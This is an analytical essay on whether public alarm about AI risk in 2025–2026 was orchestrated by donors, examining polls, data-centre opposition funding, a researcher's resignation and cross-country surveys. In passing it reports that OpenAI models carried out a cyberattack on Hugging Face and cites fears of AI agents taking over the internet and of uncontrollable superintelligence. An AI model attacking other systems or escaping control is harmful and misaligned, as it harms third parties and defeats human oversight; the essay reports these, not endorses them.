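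Four in ten people is a large number, even if other fears are more common, and the Pulse survey suggests that Americans don't choose between kinds of risk in the way that campaigners do. Rethink Priorities asked about half of its sample how far they agreed with several statements, on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement averaged 1.4 for a statement about ethical problems such as bias and privacy violations, 1.2 for one about severe danger from AI, and 1.0 for a third that ethical problems deserved attention ahead of more speculative harms. People who agreed with one of these tended to agree with the others, even though the third plays down the danger described in the second. Many respondents seem to have a general unease about AI, and so express concern about whichever risk a pollster mentions.

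Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a pool of 18, with three on each of six themes. For each set, respondents picked the message that would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition, and the one that would make them least likely. Respondents had to choose, so they couldn't call everything important. Jobs ranked first, children second and weapons of mass destruction third. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

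This result doesn't show which risks people fear most. The same paper cites polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. By that measure, loss of control worries about as many people as unemployment does, but it moves fewer of them to act. The foundation also found that AI was a low priority for people, who ranked it as a problem below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

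Search data show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" were very low even at their peak, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. His family's lawsuit drew more attention to regulation than either of the famous open letters had.

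All this is strong evidence against the claim that funded campaigns created public alarm about AI. The claim that they enlarged it has some support from YouGov's polls of early 2025, but little from other evidence. Monmouth found 55% worried about human survival in January 2023, and YouGov found 43% in June 2025. The two polls used different methods and wording, so they don't prove that worry fell, but they show no sign of a large rise.

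### When campaigners changed the subject

The accusers can fairly reply to the argument from subject matter that campaigns such as FLI's now talk about work and family, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. A parent who worries about chatbots in 2026 may therefore have picked up that worry from a campaign whose donors care most about extinction.

The paper offers the accusers more support than that. Its writers hope that pressure over jobs and children will create "policy demand" for safety tests, audits and liability rules, which would also guard against catastrophe. They call this a spillover and admit that it may not happen. Someone who signs a petition about teenagers and chatbots might reasonably want to know that its organisers have a broader aim. Still, the plan is public, and people who want safer chatbots for their children would get what they asked for.

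Public worry came before the campaigns, which limits what the reply can show. In 2023 about three quarters of Americans told Gallup they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Monmouth had found similar pessimism in 2015. The Seismic Foundation measured worry about jobs and relationships in June 2025, tested messages in October and published its advice in November. FLI's campaign came three months later. The campaigners chose these subjects because people were already worried about them. They may well have added to the worry, but trying to turn an existing fear into political pressure is closest to the politicisation claim.

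### Who pays for opposition to data centres

Opposition to data centres is now the most active part of the backlash against AI. Data Center Watch, a research firm, counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In those three months, developers delayed or cancelled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion. Tech Policy Press reports that Data Center Watch has close ties to 10a Labs, which gathers intelligence for AI companies. The figures therefore come from a business that helps developers anticipate opposition, not from the protesters.

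Opponents of AI data centers mostly give practical reasons. When Quinnipiac offered them three, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* let people answer in their own words, which better shows what was on their minds. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining opposition came from worries about AI itself.

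Fortune (2026) found that only 8% of Americans know for sure that there is a data centre near their home, and another 15% think there might be. So most opponents of data centres have formed their view from news, neighbours or campaigns, and it is reasonable to ask who funds the campaigns.

In May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that opposition to data centres was "not organic" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* reports his view that the money flows through climate organisations that took up data centres after their original cause lost popularity. The American Energy Institute, an advocacy group, traced at least $39 million in foreign money to 12 organisations that oppose data centres, but Cowboy State Daily (2026), which reported the figure, had not verified it. Even if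 the figure is right, it has the same weakness as Sacks's $1 billion. If these are climate groups that changed their focus, as Burgum says, some of the money must have paid for their other work.

The claim that China is behind the opposition has even less support. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a report by the broadcaster NPR, says the investor Kevin O'Leary accused two Utah organisations of working for the Chinese government against a giant data centre he was promoting. NPR checked the tax records of one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other years of the past decade. OpenAI banned a group of probably Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres, but said the posts had little effect and the debate already existed. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence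 campaigns at Clemson University, had found little else, though he could not rule out secret payments to influencers. In his August review, Masley also judged the evidence weak, but he found that fringe groups with funding from a billionaire sympathetic to China's ruling party had helped to block projects in one or two places.

Some American climate donors openly support the movement. The Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive protest, wrote in Common Dreams (2026) that more than a third of its grants so far that year had gone to groups planning campaigns about data centres and AI, but that the movement as a whole was running on "almost no institutional money". The fund had a motive to make the movement sound poor because it was appealing for donations, but NPR's findings in Utah fit its description. Established climate groups were interested too. Climate Power, an advocacy group,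 surveyed 5,428 people around the start of February, and its *Polling Memo* (2026) reports that voters favoured data centres that run on clean energy by 25 points. In *Climate activists take on a new foe*, Yoder (2026) reports that local fights over data centres gave the climate movement new energy as its wider agenda stalled.

Some climate money has supported negotiation over data centres rather than protest against them. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of the largest climate funders, supported private talks between environmental groups and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Nvidia, aimed at agreeing terms for building data centres. More than 100 green and progressive groups objected, and the organisers called off a meeting in November, according to *Climate funders convened a data center forum. They triggered a reckoning* (Governors' Wind Energy Coalition, 2026). If large foundations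 were directing the opposition, they would presumably have had less trouble getting it to negotiate.

As far as is known, climate donors provide most of the traceable outside money, and the AI safety donors whom Sacks and Weiss-Blatt accuse are not prominent among the funders. The largest single sum announced for local campaigns is meant to promote data centres rather than oppose them. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that a group backed by Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says it has $50 million for this purpose, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

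## Was the surge of alarm in September 2026 orchestrated?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By 25 September the posts had 173 million views, according to Johnston. Within a week of the resignation, the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development, and President Trump had called the fear a hoax.

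### Why this resignation and not the others

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's warning with similar ones from people who had left AI companies earlier. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his warning got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's warning passed 100 million views within days.

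A view only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several views. Lichtenberg at one point writes of "over 100 million accounts", which overstates the reach. But the gap between Coxon and the others is far too large to be explained by the way views are counted.

The comparison counts against the idea that donors' money produced the surge. Open Philanthropy's giving for AI safety roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, yet Sharma's post got about a sixth as many views as Leike's. All the Frame fellows' posts from early 2026 together got about 4% as many views as Coxon's. Safety groups would presumably have arranged 173 million views sooner if they had known how.

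Several things were different in September. Coxon's colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Politicians responded within about 48 hours, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres had made the public more receptive.

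The summer had also brought alarming news. ABC News reports that in July, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter that month asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. In a conversation published by The Argument before Coxon resigned, Kobe Yank-Jacobs had asked what might make AI a more salient issue and worried that the answer was "a crisis", and the July attack was much closer to one than any open letter had been.

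On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call. Polls from the following weeks therefore measure the combined effect of Coxon's posts, Amodei's essay and the president's reply to both.

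### What changed in the polls

According to Johnston, polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that the salience of AI rose more in one week than in the whole past year.

Opinion changed less clearly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in late September, when AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults. But earlier polls had already found majorities who thought so. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Fox News poll from January that found 59%, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for an Economist/YouGov poll in May. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published on 16 September, covers a survey in which only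 half of voters said the same.

Quinnipiac University offers a cleaner comparison because it asked one question both in March and in September.

| What people were asked about | Before 8 September 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI development: too fast | 59% (Fox News, January 2026); 71% (Economist/YouGov, May 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC, 24–28 September) |
| AI in daily life: more harm than good | 55% (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac, published 30 September) |
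| AI as a threat to human survival: very or somewhat worried or concerned | 55% (Monmouth, January 2023) | 73% (Quinnipiac, published 30 September) |

The harm figure did not rise, so the most widely seen warning about AI risk to date doesn't seem to have turned more people against AI in their daily lives.

Fear for human survival probably did grow. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned about it, including 38% who were very concerned. No earlier poll asked the same question, but Monmouth asked a similar one more than three and a half years before, and 55% were very or somewhat worried, including 25% who were very worried. Because the polls are so far apart, we can't tell how much of the 18-point difference arose in September.

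*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. "Terrified" is too strong for that answer, although 17% said they were almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out.

Even in September, many people's fears differed from Coxon's. When Quinnipiac University asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried about models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

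Fewer people supported a halt when a poll also offered a slowdown. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause in development. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Fear of extinction also seems to have grown much more among liberals than among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals are worried, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

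Trump's posts came a few days before that poll and may have held Republican concern down. But the parties had already differed in March, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

### The accusation, and the evidence for it

Doubts about Coxon appeared quickly in the conservative press. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), published on the site Townhall two days after the resignation, questioned the official version. Basu reports that in the same week, Sacks and his All-In co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with the growing threat to the big AI companies from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. By 16 September, Sacks was suggesting that the resignation itself was "orchestrated", according to *David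 Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

Trump went furthest, posting on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and accusing Democrats of stoking the panic. He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. The same day, he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) calls the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley a "marriage of convenience".

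These statements identify people who might gain from the alarm, which is a reason to investigate but not evidence that anyone planned the surge. In the posts that ABC News and Basu quote, Trump mentions no payment and names no organiser.

Polling offers some evidence against the theory that Democrats started the panic to win votes. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on AI, and that this was the poll's only good news for the party. In the later AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. These results make the motive less plausible, but Democrats could still have started the panic and failed to gain from it.

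Trump's message did not do well either. Only 31% approved of how he was dealing with AI, according to Labow. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that in an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters thought his administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

One document does show organised preparation in the weeks before the surge. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes research into how to win support for six AI policies, including a "kill switch" for emergencies and stronger export controls on AI chips. People supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The researchers also tried to make people worry by citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

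The accusers are right that somebody was working on how to spread fear of catastrophe. But nothing in the document connects it to Coxon, and its main finding about fear was that the tested argument fell short with half of its audience. That finding resembles YouGov's trend, in which only liberals grew more worried, because the same executives were giving the same warnings in the news.

### Do AI companies spread the fear themselves?

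Some critics on the other side of politics also think the fear is manufactured, but they blame the AI companies. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, published a clear version of this argument in April 2026, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). It opens with a December 1953 meeting where American cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies use a new tactic, which is to distract attention from the harm their products do now by talking about how dangerous future products might be.

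Kayser-Bril relies mostly on timing. Before 2023, official American and European documents about AI risk dealt with problems such as discrimination and never mentioned the collapse of society. Some executives then signed the pause letter, which none of them obeyed, and the extinction statement followed. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words and, moments later, praised the American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this in secret and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

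This is a reasonable account of how talk of extinction could have served the companies in 2023, but the fact that they benefited doesn't show that they planned it. The account also doesn't easily explain why Hinton left Google to give the same warning, or why people with no company to protect had been giving it for years.

The events of September 2026 fit badly with the theory that AI companies orchestrated the alarm for their own benefit. Coxon accused his employer of recklessness, and Hubinger said it had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. Both statements were poor advertising for the company. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because investors thought a slower build-out would reduce demand for chips and construction materials. By the end of the month, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards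 even if that slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. A company that hoped to avoid regulation would not want any of this.

Trump unintentionally made the same point by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He was mocking their business sense, but anyone who thinks the warnings are a sales technique would struggle to answer his question. In the Politico poll, only 26% of respondents called the warnings a marketing stunt.

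The narrower charge that large AI companies could benefit from the alarm is more plausible. Safety rules might cost them little and shut out smaller rivals, and an agreement to slow down might keep today's leaders ahead. The All-In hosts had this in mind when they mentioned open-source AI. These incentives could explain why Amodei and Altman welcomed the alarm once it had started, but not why Coxon resigned or why so many people read his posts.

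### Who organised the counterattack?

Johnston asked instead who was attacking the people who warned about AI. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the claim that the panic was manufactured. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before, but each became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

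Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House, including Leading the Future, a16z, Innovation Council Action and the All-In podcast. Others, such as Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", had no known ties, and a few were left-wing writers who dismissed the safety warnings as industry hype.

The study helps show who was speaking, but Johnston searched for posts that made these attacks, so his sample leaves out the much larger crowd that was spreading Coxon's warning. His charts count how often accounts posted, which is a poor measure of how many people read them. Shared ties don't prove coordination either, since investors who oppose regulation would have objected to Amodei's essay without being asked.

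The Midas Project, which owns Model Republic, criticizes AI companies, and this may have affected how Johnston described the two sides. He calls the sudden rise in support for AI safety a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they already held, and the sudden rise in attacks on it a "concerted messaging campaign". Both rises began within days of the same resignation, and both had well-funded groups behind them, as he acknowledges.

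But his claim had more support than his method alone could provide. Dowdell's later investigation of Urban Legend is the closest thing to a money trail that anyone has published for either side's social media posts that autumn.

### A surge that needs no organiser

Lichtenberg suggests another explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can recall hearing about it. One person's warning makes the danger easier for others to recall. Some of them repeat the warning, which makes the danger seem more plausible to the next person, so alarm can keep growing even without new evidence.

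People can also copy one another for rational reasons, in what economists call an information cascade. Suppose each person has a private hunch about whether a warning is serious, and these hunches are right 60% of the time. The first two people who see the warning think it is serious and share it. A third person thinks it is nonsense but sees that two others disagreed. Two hunches outweigh one, so the third person shares it too, and so does everyone after that. The thousandth share then carries no more information than the second. If the warning is baseless, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two people are both fooled and everyone else follows them.

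A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the 173 million views aren't evidence that Coxon was right, and this account doesn't imply that he was wrong.

A cascade explains the differences in reach better than orchestration does. In a cascade, small accidents, such as who happens to share a message in the first hour, decide which of several similar messages takes off. Leike, Sharma and Coxon could therefore say much the same thing to very different effect without anyone having planned it. A cascade would also make people seem to agree more than they privately do, which could be why attention to AI soared while the share expecting more harm than good did not change. However, this explanation can be made to fit almost any sudden success after the fact. It also does not rule out an organiser, because a publicist can try to start a cascade on purpose.

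### What evidence of orchestration would look like

Evidence that somebody staged the surge would have to date from before 8 September or show that people were paid. Examples would be a contract between Coxon and a public relations firm, payments to the accounts that first spread his posts, or messages in which advocacy groups agreed on what to say and when. A cluster of new accounts posting the same words within minutes would also suggest staging. As far as is known, nobody has published evidence of any of these.

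Coxon may have warned colleagues or reporters beforehand, which would not be surprising, since the Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of people before it released the pause letter. Evidence of such warnings would support Goertzel's view that a network helped with the publicity. It would not support Sacks's suggestion about the resignation, or show that the hundreds of politicians, employees and ordinary users who reacted had been told what to say.

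X has the most useful records, which could show where the posts' early views came from and whether its recommendation system boosted the posts unusually. Musk, who owns X, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown days later, so it would be better for an outside researcher to examine the records than for X to do it.

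## Are people alarmed in countries where little was spent?

People in several countries without any known campaign worry about AI roughly as much as Americans do. If campaigns had created the alarm, people in those countries should be calm. Sacks's main evidence that campaigns had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI was a comparison with China. According to Roytburg, he cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But that difference is older than the campaigns.

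### Where the 83% and the 39% come from

Both figures come from a survey by the polling company Ipsos, which questioned 23,685 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024. Respondents said whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford University included the figures in its yearly statistical report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025).

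The two open letters of 2023 had appeared by then, but most of the known spending on reaching the public came later, so it can't have affected the 39%.

Ipsos had put the same statement to people in 28 countries in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Its *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans agreed. The gap was 43 points then and 44 points in 2024, and both groups had become slightly more positive about AI in the meantime. If propaganda turned Americans against AI, it must have done so mostly before the end of 2021, when donors were paying for research and no large publicity programme seems to have existed.

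Americans were not unusual in 2021. The French (31%), Canadians (32%) and Dutch (33%) were even less likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while Saudis (76%), Indians (71%) and Peruvians (70%) were nearly as positive as the Chinese. Nobody has suggested that AI safety donors caused the 39-point gap between France and Peru. Sacks could answer that Bostrom, Musk and others had been warning Americans since 2014, but whatever makes the French more sceptical than Peruvians may also make Americans more sceptical than the Chinese.

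Canadians ranked 27th of the 28 nationalities in expecting AI to improve their lives. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022) blamed government and business for doing a poor job of explaining and promoting the technology, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's conclusion. Low scores have thus been blamed on both too much persuasion and too little, and the data don't prove either explanation.

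The Chinese figure may also not represent the general population. Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022) draws on online interviews with about 1,000 people in mainland China, conducted between 19 November and 3 December 2021. They were more urban, more educated or richer than the population as a whole, and Ipsos advises treating them as its more "connected" part. The 83% comes from the 2024 survey in the same series, so the same caution very likely applies.

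Such a sample probably makes China look too positive, but not by enough to explain the gap. In 2021, an average of 59% of the most educated respondents across all 28 countries saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 52% of all respondents. If the pattern held in China, a sample of only highly educated people would be about seven points too positive. People who are not online may differ more. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, although they did not praise everything about it, since only 48% expected AI to make employment better for them and their families.

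### How other surveys rank the countries

International surveys since then have covered different countries and asked different questions. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) covers 25 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37. A Russian news item, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* ("People around the world told what they expect from AI"; АПН, 2026), lists many of the second survey's national results. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) uses the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes in 29 countries ask the same questions. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents Gallup's results from another set of 37 countries.

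| Survey | What people had to judge | Gloomiest countries | Most positive or least worried countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, late 2021 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | France 31% agree; Canada 32%; Netherlands 33%; United States 35% | China 78% agree; Saudi Arabia 76%; India 71% |
| Pew, spring 2025 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | United States and Italy, 50% more concerned | South Korea 16%; India 19% |
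| Pew, 2026 | The same | Australia 53%; United States and Brazil 52%; Canada 50% | Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh, where excitement is more common than concern |
| Pew, 2026 | AI's effect on the number of jobs | Australia and South Korea, 76% expect losses; United States 71% | Nigeria 26% |
| ISSP, late 2022 to early 2026 | AI taking over many jobs within ten years | Philippines, about 82% worried | Finland, about 43% |
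| Gallup, 2026 | Positive and negative feelings about AI | United States, Egypt and Palestine, where negative feelings outweigh positive ones | The other 34 countries |

Americans rank near the top of most of these lists. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that only Italians matched them in Pew's 2025 survey, and TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) ranks them third for pessimism about jobs. Sacks was therefore right that Americans are unusually negative about AI, but he mistakenly treated the most positive large country as typical. Pew Research Center found that a median of 34% across the 25 countries were more concerned than excited, and Futurism notes that no more than 30% were mainly excited in any country.

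Surveys from the same year can also give opposite impressions. On 17 September 2026, Pew's findings suggested that people worldwide were more concerned than excited about AI. Six days later, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported Gallup's result that good feelings outnumbered bad ones nearly everywhere. The two pollsters surveyed different countries, and their questions differed. Pew's question about AI in daily life brings to mind something spreading whether people like it or not, while Gallup's was about their feelings. Gallup's partner in the project is Microsoft, which sells AI. This doesn't prove bias, but critics who distrust polls funded by safety groups should apply the same standard to this one.

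Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho point out that a question that's clear in one country can be confusing in another, because familiarity with AI varies so much. Small differences between countries are therefore not worth interpreting.

Worry about AI is also becoming more prominent abroad. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). The countries included Vietnam, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil.

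### Worry without a known campaign

There seems to be no public breakdown of AI safety spending by country, so a rough ranking has to rely on where the known campaigns were based and whom they addressed. The United States is clearly first, because FLI's advertisements targeted it and the Center for AI Safety, the AI Policy Institute and the Frame Fellowship are based there. Britain is second because of ControlAI. Nobody seems to have documented a large publicity campaign in the other countries discussed here, but the journalists and critics who traced the money were mostly interested in American groups, so they may have missed funding elsewhere.

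Italy is the clearest counterexample to the claim that funded campaigns created public alarm about AI. Half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, the same share as in the United States. In 2021, only 26% of Italians told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, one of the lowest figures in that survey. The two questions are too different to measure a change, but if Italian concern grew a great deal, it grew without any campaign that the donors' critics have identified.

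Brazil and Greece are similar cases. In 2026, Brazilians were as concerned as Americans. Greece was among the five most concerned countries in Pew's 2025 survey, and a year later 68% of Greeks expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Australians, at 53%, were slightly more concerned than Americans, but they are a weaker example because they can watch ControlAI's sponsored videos and read Time as easily as Americans can.

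General concern about AI has been low in South Korea and Japan. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited in 2025, the lowest share among the 25 countries surveyed, and only 20% of Japanese said in 2021 that AI made them nervous. But people in both countries have been very pessimistic about AI's effect on work, without prompting from safety groups. In 2021, just 19% of South Koreans and 22% of Japanese expected AI to improve employment, compared with 31% of Americans. By 2026, South Koreans were tied with Australians as the most likely to expect job losses, and 54% of them thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest share in any country surveyed.

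According to АПН's summary of the Pew survey, the growth in concern about AI over the past few years has come from the young, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Concern also rose sharply among Americans under 30. Videos from San Francisco might have influenced young Australians, but they are unlikely to have caused a similar shift in Poland and Japan. Something that reached all these countries, such as chatbots themselves or news about entry-level jobs, is a better explanation.

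Britain is the best candidate for a country with funded campaigners and only moderate concern, but survey results conflict on how concerned Britons are. In Pew's 2026 survey, 61% of Britons expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, well below the figure for South Korea or Greece. Diego-Rosell told 404 Media that Britain was near the top of Gallup's list for worry, along with the Netherlands, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta.

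### Ranking eight countries

Comparing countries on Sacks's own measure can show whether those with more funding are more sceptical. In the table, the country ranked 1 for scepticism is the one where people were least likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in 2024. The country ranked 1 for funding had the most known spending on reaching the public.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks, 2021 | The same, 2024 | Change | Rank by scepticism, 2024 | Rank by known funding |
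|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 33% | 36% | +3 | 1 | 3 (tied) |
| United States | 35% | 39% | +4 | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 32% | 40% | +8 | 3 | 3 (tied) |
| France | 31% | 41% | +10 | 4 | 3 (tied) |
| Australia | 37% | 44% | +7 | 5 | 3 (tied) |
| Great Britain | 38% | 46% | +8 | 6 | 2 |
| Germany | 37% | 47% | +10 | 7 | 3 (tied) |
| China | 78% | 83% | +5 | 8 | 3 (tied) |

The rank correlation is about 0.2, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). For the 2021 figures it is about −0.2. With only eight countries, chance could easily produce either number.

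Americans moved from fourth most sceptical to second, which is the direction the accusers would expect, because optimism grew more slowly in the United States than in most of the other Western countries. Donors might have slowed that growth a little, which would be consistent with the enlargement claim. But optimism grew even more slowly in the Netherlands, and the difference between four points and eight is within the sampling error of surveys this small.

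Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) extends the results to 2025. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks had by then risen by 12 points in Germany since the first survey, ten in France and nine in China, but only five in Britain. Britain's gain had been eight points in 2024, so its share fell by three points over the year, while the shares in Germany and China rose. ControlAI was campaigning in Britain at the time, but the fall could also be due to chance, since Ipsos gives a margin of error of 3.5 points for a single sample of 1,000.

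This is weak evidence, mostly because the funding ranks are crude. Six of the eight countries are tied, and the ranks are based on where campaigns are located, not on audited sums. The ranks also depend on how the Kurzgesagt grants are counted. The channel is German, so counting Open Philanthropy's $7.3 million as German spending would put Germany near the top for funding, even though Germans are the most positive Westerners in the table. But the films have a worldwide audience and are mostly not about AI.

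The correlation also depends on which countries are included. Replacing the Netherlands and Germany with India and Mexico, which are both more positive about AI, would raise it to about 0.4 without any new information about donors. A comparison of only two countries, like the one Sacks made, can give almost any answer depending on which two are picked.

### Money of another kind

National income predicts attitudes to AI much better than campaign spending does. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* compares the Ipsos results with gross domestic product (GDP) per person. In every country with GDP below about $36,000 per person, adjusted for local prices, most people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. People in richer countries were more cautious, except in Singapore, where they were very positive.

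Ipsos's sampling may explain some of this pattern. In 12 of the 28 countries it surveyed in 2021, including Brazil, China, India and South Africa, the online samples were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. All 12 were emerging economies, and people with more education and income tend to like AI more. But Pew also finds that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, so the sampling probably exaggerates the pattern rather than creating it. Brazil is the opposite kind of exception from Singapore, because it is much poorer than the United States but just as concerned.

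Researchers still have to explain why income would affect alarm about AI. One possible reason is hope for economic growth. Capstick reports that 72% of people in China and 54% in Indonesia expected AI to improve their country's economy, while fewer than 25% did in the United States, Canada, Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands. People who have seen living standards rise quickly alongside new technology have reason to expect that to continue. But expecting AI to help the economy is itself a favourable opinion of AI, so this explanation is close to circular.

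Distrust may better explain the alarm in the United States. Futurism reports that in Pew's 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with a median of 55% across all the countries surveyed. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* argues that AI rests on "weak social pillars" in America, where many people already believe that the economy is rigged for the rich. Americans were the most likely of 32 nationalities to think AI would make their economy worse. But American workers were less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally, which suggests that their pessimism was more about the system they live in than their own prospects.

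People distrusted companies that use AI before the campaigns began. In 2021, only 35% of Americans trusted them as much as other companies, about the same as in Britain (35%), Canada (34%) and France (34%), and less than half the share in China (76%). But distrust does not always produce fear. Only 39% of Japanese people trusted these companies as much as others, yet the Japanese were the least nervous people in the survey.

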